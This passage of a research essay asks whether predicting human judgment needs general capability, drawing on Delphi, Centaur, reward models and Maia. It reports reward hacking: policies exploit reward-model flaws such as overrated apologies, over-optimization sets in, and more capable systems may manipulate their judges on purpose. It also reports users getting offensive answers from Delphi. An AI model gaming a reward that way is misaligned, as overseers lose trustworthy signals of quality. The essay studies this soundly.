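The 46 tasks also include no planning, negotiation or persuasion, so the results provide no direct evidence about whether a model could lose its strategic capability and still predict people.

Social neurons also need suitable input. In Han and colleagues' models, they were concentrated in the middle and later layers, while language neurons were also common in the early ones. By the time input reaches a social neuron, earlier layers have already identified who did what to whom. AlKhamissi and colleagues found the same order in their system, which sent most tokens to the language expert first. If the social part were extracted and run alone, it would lack the input it needs.

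A developer could keep the early layers too, and perhaps prune much of the rest. Even if this worked, it wouldn't show that a model could *learn* to predict people without first becoming generally capable. All the models in these studies learned from broad collections of text. AlKhamissi and colleagues' social expert began as a copy of a complete language model, and training on a thousand or so examples only specialized it. The man with aphasia had likewise learned to reason about beliefs while his language was intact.

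Han and colleagues suggest that the separation arises because a network learning many skills at once does better if it keeps them in different neurons. Otherwise, improving one skill would disturb the others. If they are right, the separation results from learning many skills together, so it gives no reason to expect that a network could learn the social skill alone.

There is an older argument that an AI system couldn't model human judgment without being generally capable. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a challenge from the philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny, who asked what information people are supposed to ignore when they make social judgments. Almost any fact might matter. For example, knowing about parking spots helps predict where a driver will go, and there is no obvious boundary between knowing about drivers and knowing about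 parking.

This argument is strongest for the hard cases. A model needs only one fact about gyms to infer that Ali wants to exercise, and a narrow system could store many such facts. It could also learn a lot about parking without learning to plan a robbery, so a system can need broad knowledge without needing every general ability. But it still needs that knowledge, and in a large model much of it may lie outside the neurons that look social.

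## Delphi and Centaur: models trained only on human judgments and choices

Researchers can train a model solely to predict people, instead of looking for a social part inside a general model. Delphi predicts moral judgments, and Centaur predicts choices in psychology experiments. Both are somewhat less specialised than this suggests, because they started as language models already trained on a huge amount of general text.

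### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. A user describes a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi gives a short verdict, such as "it's bad". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. The researchers started with a version of T5-11B, Google's 11-billion-parameter language model, that had extra training on common-sense questions. Moral judgment often depends on common-sense knowledge. Seeing why a child shouldn't touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing what would happen. The researchers then trained this model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations.

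Nearly 90% of the Norm Bank comes from a single earlier dataset of social rules of thumb. The Norm Bank contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments because Jiang and colleagues also generated variants automatically. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement that doing so is rude, which Delphi should reject. Most of the raters were educated white Americans, so Delphi predicts the judgments of that group.

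Delphi's judgments matched those of human raters on 92.8% of 1,000 Norm Bank situations that were not in its training data. GPT-3, which is about 16 times as large, scored 60.2% without worked examples in the prompt and 82.8% with them. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples.

Some of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 probably comes from familiarity with the test. A few worked examples raised GPT-3's score by almost 23 points, putting it ahead of GPT-4. So few examples can't have taught GPT-3 much about morality, and mostly showed it what kind of answer the raters expected. Delphi had learned this from the whole Norm Bank. GPT-4 might also have done much better with examples.

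Delphi also handled context well. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child to be okay, and killing one to please a child to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind. When added context changed people's judgment, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and in about three quarters of cases it moved by the same amount.

### What users found

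People soon began trying to get offensive answers from Delphi's public website. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that they easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also classified spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but not spending $15 billion.

Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that a certain group has a certain human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% of them overall, but 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have" to "should have" lowered the overall rejection rate to 0.2%, so Delphi may have treated some of the statements as descriptions of how the world is. Its judgments also missed some cultural norms. For example, it labeled eating with the left hand in India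 normal, though many people there find it offensive.

A system that searches for actions Delphi approves of could find Delphi's errors even at an error rate of about 1%. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that can lead Delphi into mistakes people rarely make. An optimizer could easily discover the trick of adding a good purpose to a terrible act. Jiang and colleagues also had Delphi choose among sentences that GPT-2 proposed for a story. Readers rated the resulting stories as kinder and fairer, but this was a gentler test because GPT-2 wasn't searching for bad sentences that Delphi would approve.

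### Averages and moral understanding

Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole Delphi project. Delphi learned from a crowd's judgments, but its answers read as moral prescriptions. They argued that averaging people's judgments is not moral understanding. The average can carry a prejudice that most of the crowd shares, and it leaves out people's reasons for their judgments. They would rather see work on existing uses of AI, with clear accountability for the people who build it.

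In the later journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They write that Delphi describes the judgments of particular people, which they themselves don't necessarily endorse, and that it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also agree that a crowd can share prejudices, and turn to the philosopher John Rawls for a remedy. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later added that general principles should be able to correct those judgments.

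Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system along these lines. It collects Delphi's verdicts on a situation, its rewordings and its parts, and adds the verdicts of rules such as "do not kill". It then looks for the largest set of verdicts that don't contradict each other. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries from users of the website and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

A system that only has to predict what people will say doesn't need moral understanding. Talat and colleagues' objection matters more if the goal is to predict what people would say after careful thought. The Norm Bank consists mostly of quick reactions to one-line descriptions, so it contains little information about how those reactions would change with more thought.

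### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur in the Nature paper *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wanted one model that could predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. To train it, they assembled Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The experiments test, among other things, how people gamble, remember, learn categories and find the best of several slot machines. Each record is a plain-English transcript of one person's session. In one trial, the participant might see a small white triangle, press R and learn that R was correct. A session can include hundreds of trials.

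Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a small addition. Binz and colleagues left the original parameters frozen and trained a *low-rank adapter*, which changes each table of parameters $W$ in a restricted way:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA$$

$B$ is a tall, thin table with $r$ columns, $A$ is a short, wide one with $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Binz and colleagues used 8 for both $r$ and $\alpha$. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072, or 0.2% as many. Training penalized only errors in predicting the participant's choices, so it did not reward the model for writing instructions or inventing stimuli. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

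Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. The score for each choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) lists the published scores next to those of models that psychologists designed for each type of experiment.

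| Experiment | Guessing | Psychologists' model | Llama before fine-tuning | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two gambles | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Planning over two steps | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Spotting a repeat of an earlier item | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 1.10 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| Exploring two slot machines | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

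On the gambles, Centaur typically gave about 65% probability to the participant's choice, compared with 52% for the psychologists' model. It beat the psychologists' models in nearly all the experiments, though not on the slot machines. Llama also beat some of those models before any training on Psych-101.

Centaur also did well on some experiments that differed from those in its training data. Binz and colleagues changed the cover story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a task that had two, and tested the model on logical reasoning, which was not in Psych-101. Centaur still predicted people's responses better than Llama did.

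### Is Centaur following the experiment?

People tend to repeat themselves, so a model can often predict someone's next choice from their previous ones without understanding the task. According to Oh and Gobet, two teams found signs of this in Centaur in 2025. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed everything from the transcripts except the choices, and Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions. Centaur kept most of its accuracy in both cases, though each team tested it on only four experiments.

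Oh and Gobet provide a partial defence. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way and removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages. For an experiment with $k$ options, they measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{score on the altered transcript}}{\ln k - \text{score on the full transcript}}$$

Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage. In the next stage, Oh and Gobet also replaced details with vague phrases, so that a triangle became "a shape" and a reward became "some points". This lowered $R$ to −12%, worse than guessing. With only the choices left, $R$ was −26%. The models could mostly do without the instructions, but they relied on what participants had seen and been told.

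The negative figures probably exaggerate this reliance. None of the models was trained on transcripts with vague phrases, and a model given unfamiliar text may make confident mistakes. A model trained only on sequences of choices might do better than guessing. Oh and Gobet also studied eight small models rather than Centaur, which might use the transcripts differently.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly affected predictions of which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, a task where order shouldn't matter. It did affect predictions in an experiment where people chose between money now and more money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. A model that only continued familiar sequences would be unlikely to show this difference.

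Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur's behaviour was much less human-like when it simulated a whole session than when it predicted a participant's next choice. When predicting, it sees the person's real choices up to that point, but when simulating, it has to build on its own earlier choices. Centaur also did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test that wasn't in Psych-101. The sorting rule in this test changes without warning, and Centaur tended to keep following the old one. A model that only predicts a judge's next verdict can avoid the first problem, but not the second.

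Other critics question whether Centaur is a theory of the mind. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur performs one task, finishing a story about someone in an experiment, rather than 160. The paper adds that one can accept this and still admire how well Centaur predicts the endings. Doing only one task is an advantage for anyone who wants a narrow predictor.

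### Centaur on ordinary questions

Centaur's training carried over somewhat to SimBench, a test of predicting how groups of people answer. Centaur scored 8.54 out of 100, better than the Llama model it came from but only about half the 16.56 scored by Meta's ordinary instruction-tuned version.

Hu and colleagues argue that Centaur's training avoided the main drawback of instruction tuning, which is that it weakens a model's ability to represent disagreement. Centaur kept more of this ability from the original model, so it did relatively well where opinion was divided.

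About 7% of SimBench's questions about broad populations come from a dataset of choices between gambles that is also part of Psych-101, which Centaur was trained on. This overlap should have helped Centaur, if anything. SimBench's format probably hurt it, because Centaur was trained to predict one person's choices through a long session, whereas SimBench's questions are about a whole group and include no earlier answers.

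Training in the other direction doesn't carry over well either. A model called Socrates was trained on 2.9 million answers to social science experiments, each paired with a description of the person who gave it. On Psych-101, the version based on Llama had an average score of about 15, compared with about 1 for guessing (lower is better), which means it gave people's actual choices a probability of around 3 in 10 million. Oh and Gobet conclude that knowing how populations answer doesn't replace tracking an individual, and that learning one can interfere with the other. A score this bad also suggests that Socrates was trained to give answers in a different format. Either way, learning to predict people in one setting didn't give these models a general ability to predict them in others.

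### How much general training do they need?

Delphi was already 86.9% accurate after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training examples, or about 1,700. Training on all of them raised its accuracy to 93.2%, so a thousand times more data cut the errors by only about half. Few of the test situations can have closely resembled any of those 1,700 examples, so the model must have relied heavily on what it had learned in earlier training about libraries, funerals and driving licences. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 11-billion-parameter T5 was a better starting point than a much smaller version.

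Oh and Gobet studied the effect of size more thoroughly by fine-tuning 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They then tested the models on new participants in experiments from the training data and on experiments that weren't in it. In the table, 0% means no better than guessing and 100% means predicting every choice with certainty, which is impossible if people are partly unpredictable.

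| Model | New participants | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' models | 30% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B, not fine-tuned | 34% | 37% |
| SmolLM2 135M, fine-tuned | 35% | 16% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 47% | 43% |
| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 48% | 45% |
| Centaur (70B) | 46% | 46% |

A model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants' choices as well as Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. A small model may therefore be enough when the set of situations is fixed.

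On new experiments, however, the fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model did worse than a 14-billion-parameter model with no training on human choices. General capability helped more there than training on millions of human choices. A predictor of approval will also have to handle situations absent from its training data, where a small model is least reliable.

Even the small models had extensive general training. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, learned from trillions of tokens of text. Its success on familiar experiments shows that a small model can predict human choices, but not whether it could have learned to do so from those choices alone.

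The fine-tuning also changed the models' other abilities. Oh and Gobet compared eight models before and after it. Six became significantly worse at formal planning problems, by 4 to 15 percentage points on average, and six became worse at school mathematics. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score for predicting new participants rose from 32% to 48%, but it lost 17 points in mathematics and 6 in planning. The models' general knowledge and social common sense barely changed.

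This is some evidence against the worry that training a model to predict people better must also teach it to plan. The evidence is limited because models often lose unrelated skills during narrow training, and the planning problems were logic puzzles rather than contests with other people. The models also kept most of their planning ability. The largest Qwen3 lost about half as much in mathematics as the smallest, so a big enough model may keep both abilities. A developer who chooses a larger model because it performs better in new situations will probably get a better planner too.

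None of these teams trained a version of Delphi or Centaur from scratch. Researchers have trained models from scratch for narrower problems, some of which Oh and Gobet describe. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 choices between gambles, and it captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves from games of four-in-a-row, and the networks revealed systematic errors in an existing model of how people plan.

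These networks predict people well but have no language and no knowledge of anything outside their task. Predicting people can therefore be separated from general capability by design, at least within a small domain. The networks don't need language or outside knowledge because researchers had already reduced each situation to a few payoffs and probabilities, or to the positions of pieces on a board.

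Moral situations are much harder to reduce in this way. A network trained from scratch on only the Norm Bank would have to learn English, and whatever it could about the world, from one-line descriptions. It might learn that people disapprove of mixing bleach with ammonia if someone had rated that example. But without knowing that the mixture produces poisonous gas, it would have little basis for judging other dangerous mixtures.

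## Reward models: small judges of large systems

Delphi and Centaur were research projects. Among models of human judgment, reward models have the most influence on AI products. They are scoring networks like the one Christiano and colleagues trained on comparisons made by people. When a company trains an assistant to get high scores from a reward model, the assistant picks up the reward model's mistakes about people, so if the reward model overrates flattery, the assistant will learn to flatter.

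A basic reward model also comes close to the predictor that can't plan, because it only takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number.

### From rankings to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors compared answers from language models. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gave six to 36 pairs to learn from.

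The reward model began as a version of GPT-3. The researchers removed its last layer, which produces the next token, and trained the network to output a single score instead. To predict which of two answers a person will prefer, they used the same formula as Christiano and colleagues, the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952. It can be rewritten to show that only the gap between the scores, $r_A - r_B$, matters:

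$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer A, whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102. If the gap is three points, it predicts 95%. A high score therefore means only that people would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring one, not that the answer is good.

The penalty for each pair is $-\ln P$ for the contractor's actual choice, the same measure as Centaur's score. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor preferred A and 1.31 if the contractor preferred B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty.

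The finished model predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose rankings it had learned from, and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The best possible score may be higher, because always predicting the majority's choice would match a random contractor at least as often as two random contractors match each other. That score would be about 73% if contractors were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and about 84% if they disagreed equally often on every pair. The reward model could therefore have been close to the best possible score or more than ten points below it.

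Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, while their largest *policy*, the network that writes the answers, had 175 billion. They chose the smaller reward model because it saved a lot of computing power and because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. These practical reasons don't imply that it was as accurate as a larger one would have been. Like Delphi, the reward model had learned from a great deal of general text before it was trained on human judgments.

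### Larger judges since 2022

Developers have since disclosed much bigger judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that NVIDIA made from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using the same Qwen3 model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a judge with 550 billion parameters, as many as the system it judges. All three are *generative reward models*, which produce their verdicts as text, often after writing out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers.

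*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gives feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions by taking a vote among several of its verdicts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model altogether. The same network, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in the larger version, writes and judges answers, and training improves both skills together.

Small judges are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model for open-ended questions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that companies often document these practices only partly, so it's hard to know which approach is typical.

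A judge like DeepSeek-V4's is the same model as the assistant it evaluates, so it is just as capable and doesn't show that a system can predict human judgment without general capability. It may also share the assistant's blind spots.

### Taste, facts and mathematics

Whether a reward model needs to be large depends on what it has to judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five domains, the model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores.

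Malik and colleagues trained the first three judges in this table on the same comparisons. The fourth is a specialised reward model from the company Skywork, and the last is a general assistant that the researchers asked to judge.

| Score out of 100 | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 91 | 87 | 81 | 98 | 81 |
| Safety | 90 | 88 | 80 | 97 | 88 |
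| Precise instructions | 44 | 42 | 44 | 66 | 62 |
| Several right answers | 76 | 88 | 88 | 81 | 81 |
| Factual accuracy | 74 | 81 | 75 | 85 | 76 |
| Mathematics | 62 | 70 | 72 | 78 | 90 |

The larger Llama judge was better at facts and mathematics but no better at detecting answers that were off topic or should have been refusals. In mathematics, the underlying model's ability mattered more than its size. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model was good at mathematics for its size, and the judge built from it scored within two points (about three problems) of a Llama judge ten times as large. Skywork's judge beat Gemini 2.5 Pro overall but was 12 points behind it in mathematics.

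Some of the test items show why. One question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and the wrong answers are confident statements that it is obtuse. A judge that doesn't know that an obtuse angle is more than 90° can only go by how convincing each answer looks. Another question is how Test cricket differs from the one-day game, and the judge has to know something about cricket to reject a wrong answer that includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus".

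Judging matters of taste seems to require less general capability. On *RMGAP* (2026), which covers varied preferences, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge chose the right answer from a pair 69.97% of the time, compared with 69.77% for a general model with 235 billion parameters. The small judge also ranked answers much more consistently. *PersRM-R1* (2025) tested how well models judge what suits a particular person's style. Larger general models did better than smaller ones, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose came close to one with 70 billion.

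However, a small judge may give too much weight to style. When NVIDIA trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), accuracy rose with size, and the smaller models tended to reward an answer's style rather than its overall quality. Such a judge might predict a hurried reader's judgments fairly well but a careful reader's poorly.

Good training can partly make up for a model's smaller size, even in technical subjects. In *CodeScaler* (2026), programming reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 79, 83 and 84 on a standard test. An older model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.

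### How optimization finds a judge's mistakes

Benchmarks test a judge on a fixed set of answers, but during training a policy's answers keep changing in ways that raise their scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this pattern, and the training run collapsed.

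A flaw in how a judge scores apologies barely affects its average accuracy if ordinary answers rarely contain them. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training concentrates on the answers the judge overrates. Researchers call it *over-optimization* when predicted approval keeps rising but real quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a simulated human because collecting enough real judgments would have been too expensive. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labelled pairs to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results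 with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes $n$ answers and the small judge picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy's answers with a quantity called the *KL divergence*. For best-of-n sampling it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0 for a single answer and about 5.9 for a thousand. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score $R$, measured from the starting point, follows these curves:

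$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement at first, and a larger $\beta$ means that over-optimization sets in sooner. Suppose two judges both have an $\alpha$ of 1, but $\beta$ is 0.3 for the weaker judge and 0.2 for the better one. These invented numbers give the following gold scores for best-of-n sampling.

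| Answers to choose from | Weaker judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

The two judges are nearly equally good at choosing among ten answers. The weaker one is most useful with about 43 answers and the better one with about 1,400. By 60,000 answers, the weaker judge has lost most of its benefit. A test on ordinary answers could easily fail to show the difference between them.

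Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger judges had a lower $\beta$ and reached a higher peak. Judges of every size were barely better than guessing until they had learned from about 2,000 comparisons.

The gold judge was itself a network, so the experiment can't show what happens when human raters are wrong about what they want, or when an answer only looks good to them.

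### Later confirmations and corrections

Some methods train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Over-optimization happens with these methods too, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits it well. Smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length.

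Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

Tests of the dependence on $M$, the number of comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and smaller judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The formula fitted well, although plain $\ln M$ did almost as well for the smallest judge. Under either formula, extra data helps slowly. If the improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The theory also implies that each additional unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as much data, so a developer can't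 easily optimize much harder just by collecting more ratings.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their newer benchmark predicted how well a reward model picks the best of 16 answers, with a correlation of 0.87. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 69 gave similar results, and some high scorers helped very little because they came from a different model family than the policy.

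Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar gap when they trained policies to write stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Smaller judges that reasoned before answering agreed with it more often than judges that answered directly, but in seven of eight comparisons, the policies trained with direct judges wrote better stories by the gold judge's standard. This ranking may depend on the gold judge, which also answers directly. A different model picked the stories from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance.

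In one of these experiments, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage shared the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect that nearly all the others start the same way.

### Does the judge have to keep pace?

These results support an argument against relying on a narrow model of human judgment. Such a model may predict people's judgments well on the kinds of answers it learned from, but a stronger system can produce answers unlike any of those, including ones that exploit the model's mistakes. The model may therefore need to become more capable as the system it judges does, until it is no longer narrow.

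The effect of judge size fits this argument. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter writer model with direct judges of different sizes, and its stories kept improving as the judge grew larger than the writer. The writer's best rating was 231 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter judge than with a 4-billion-parameter one, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 79% of comparisons between the two versions.

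The evidence that stronger *policies* are harder to judge is mixed. Gao and colleagues expected a policy with 6 billion parameters to over-optimize sooner than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence. Raychev and colleagues saw the expected pattern with a judge that reasons first. The two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, but the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. When the judge did not reason first, larger policies did better. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited flawed rewards less often, though a 32-billion-parameter model still did so about 12% of the time under the most favourable conditions.

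So far, it is clear that a judge must improve as developers optimize harder against it, but less clear that it must improve as the policy becomes more capable. A weak policy that writes 60,000 answers may test a judge more severely than a strong policy that writes ten. But Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, and that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

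A more capable policy is also harder to judge because people ask it harder questions. A judge that can't do the mathematics will misjudge the answers even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

Developers can reduce the pressure by stopping early, but they give up some improvement. They can also keep retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new judge for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. A small judge might keep up with the policy this way for a long time, but only while the people supplying new comparisons can still tell which answers are better.

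### When checking is easier than producing

One reply is that a judge can be weaker than the system it judges because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Most people can check a completed sudoku much faster than solve one. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) offers some support from software engineering. It used a generative reward model to choose examples of good work for training a programming agent, and found that the judge didn't have to be an expert programmer to be useful. But the agent learned from the chosen examples rather than through reinforcement learning on the judge's score, so it had much less opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes.

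A reward model may be bad at checks that are easy in principle. RewardBench 2 includes precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A very simple program can check this perfectly, yet the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored only 42% on such items. Developers therefore use programs where they can. DeepSeek, for example, checks easily verified tasks with fixed rules or test cases and uses its generative judge for the rest.

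Those programs contain no model of people, so developers can often do without one where checking is easiest. They need one for things like advice, essays and plans, where quality is partly a matter of opinion and a single hidden mistake can ruin an answer that otherwise looks excellent. Checking these can be as hard as producing them, because the judge has to know enough to find the mistake.

Debate could make such cases easier, because the opposing system points out the mistake and the judge only has to decide whether the objection is right. The judge would still need to know that an 80° angle isn't obtuse.

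## Chess, Overcooked and Diplomacy: playing well and predicting people

A reward model never has to act, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether it could plan. In games, researchers can measure planning and predicting people on the same problems. They can ask a chess program for the best move in a position or for the move a typical club player would make, and check the prediction against hundreds of millions of recorded games.

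### Maia

A chess player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. On Lichess, the free website that supplied most of the games described here, the average rating in 2020 was about 1,500, and one player in ten was above 2,000.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia to predict people's moves. Each learned from 12 million games between human players in one 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The design came from Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that learns by playing against itself. Twelve million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. Maia's training instead rewarded it for choosing the move the person chose, whether or not it was good.

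The measure of success is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move the person played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions for each rating band. They also tested Leela and Stockfish, an engine that searches possible continuations.

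| Program | Band it predicted best | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200s | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700s | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900s | 52.9% |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 1100s | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900s | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, looking 1 step ahead | 1900s | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, looking 15 steps ahead | 1900s | 41.1% |

Each Maia predicted moves best for players near the level it had learned from, and its accuracy fell for players who were much weaker or much stronger. The engines showed no such pattern. Websites often weaken Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it looks, so that ordinary people have a chance of beating it, but this didn't make its moves more like a human's. Even for weak players, the strongest versions of Stockfish predicted moves about as well as any other version.

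Stockfish and Leela are both far stronger than any person. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3,652 and 3,444, on a separate scale for engines. Strength helps somewhat with prediction, because people often find the good move, and Leela's predictions became steadily more accurate as it got stronger. But every Maia predicted players in the 1100 to 1900 bands better than any version of either engine did, even though Leela would easily beat any Maia. This is a double dissociation, because Leela is better at playing and Maia is better at predicting these players.

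Maia is also good at predicting mistakes. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that it predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time even when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen. Maia can also play chess, and its weakest versions even seem to play somewhat better than the people they learned from, perhaps because those people's individual mistakes cancel out. A system that predicts what skilled people do can use its predictions as moves, so it automatically gains some of their skill.

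### Successors to Maia

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input, which made the predictions more coherent across skill levels. Players should become steadily more likely to find the right move as they improve, and Maia-2's predictions followed that pattern in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

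*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a system that also predicts how long people think and when they resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from fast games.

| System | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
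| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | 57.1% |

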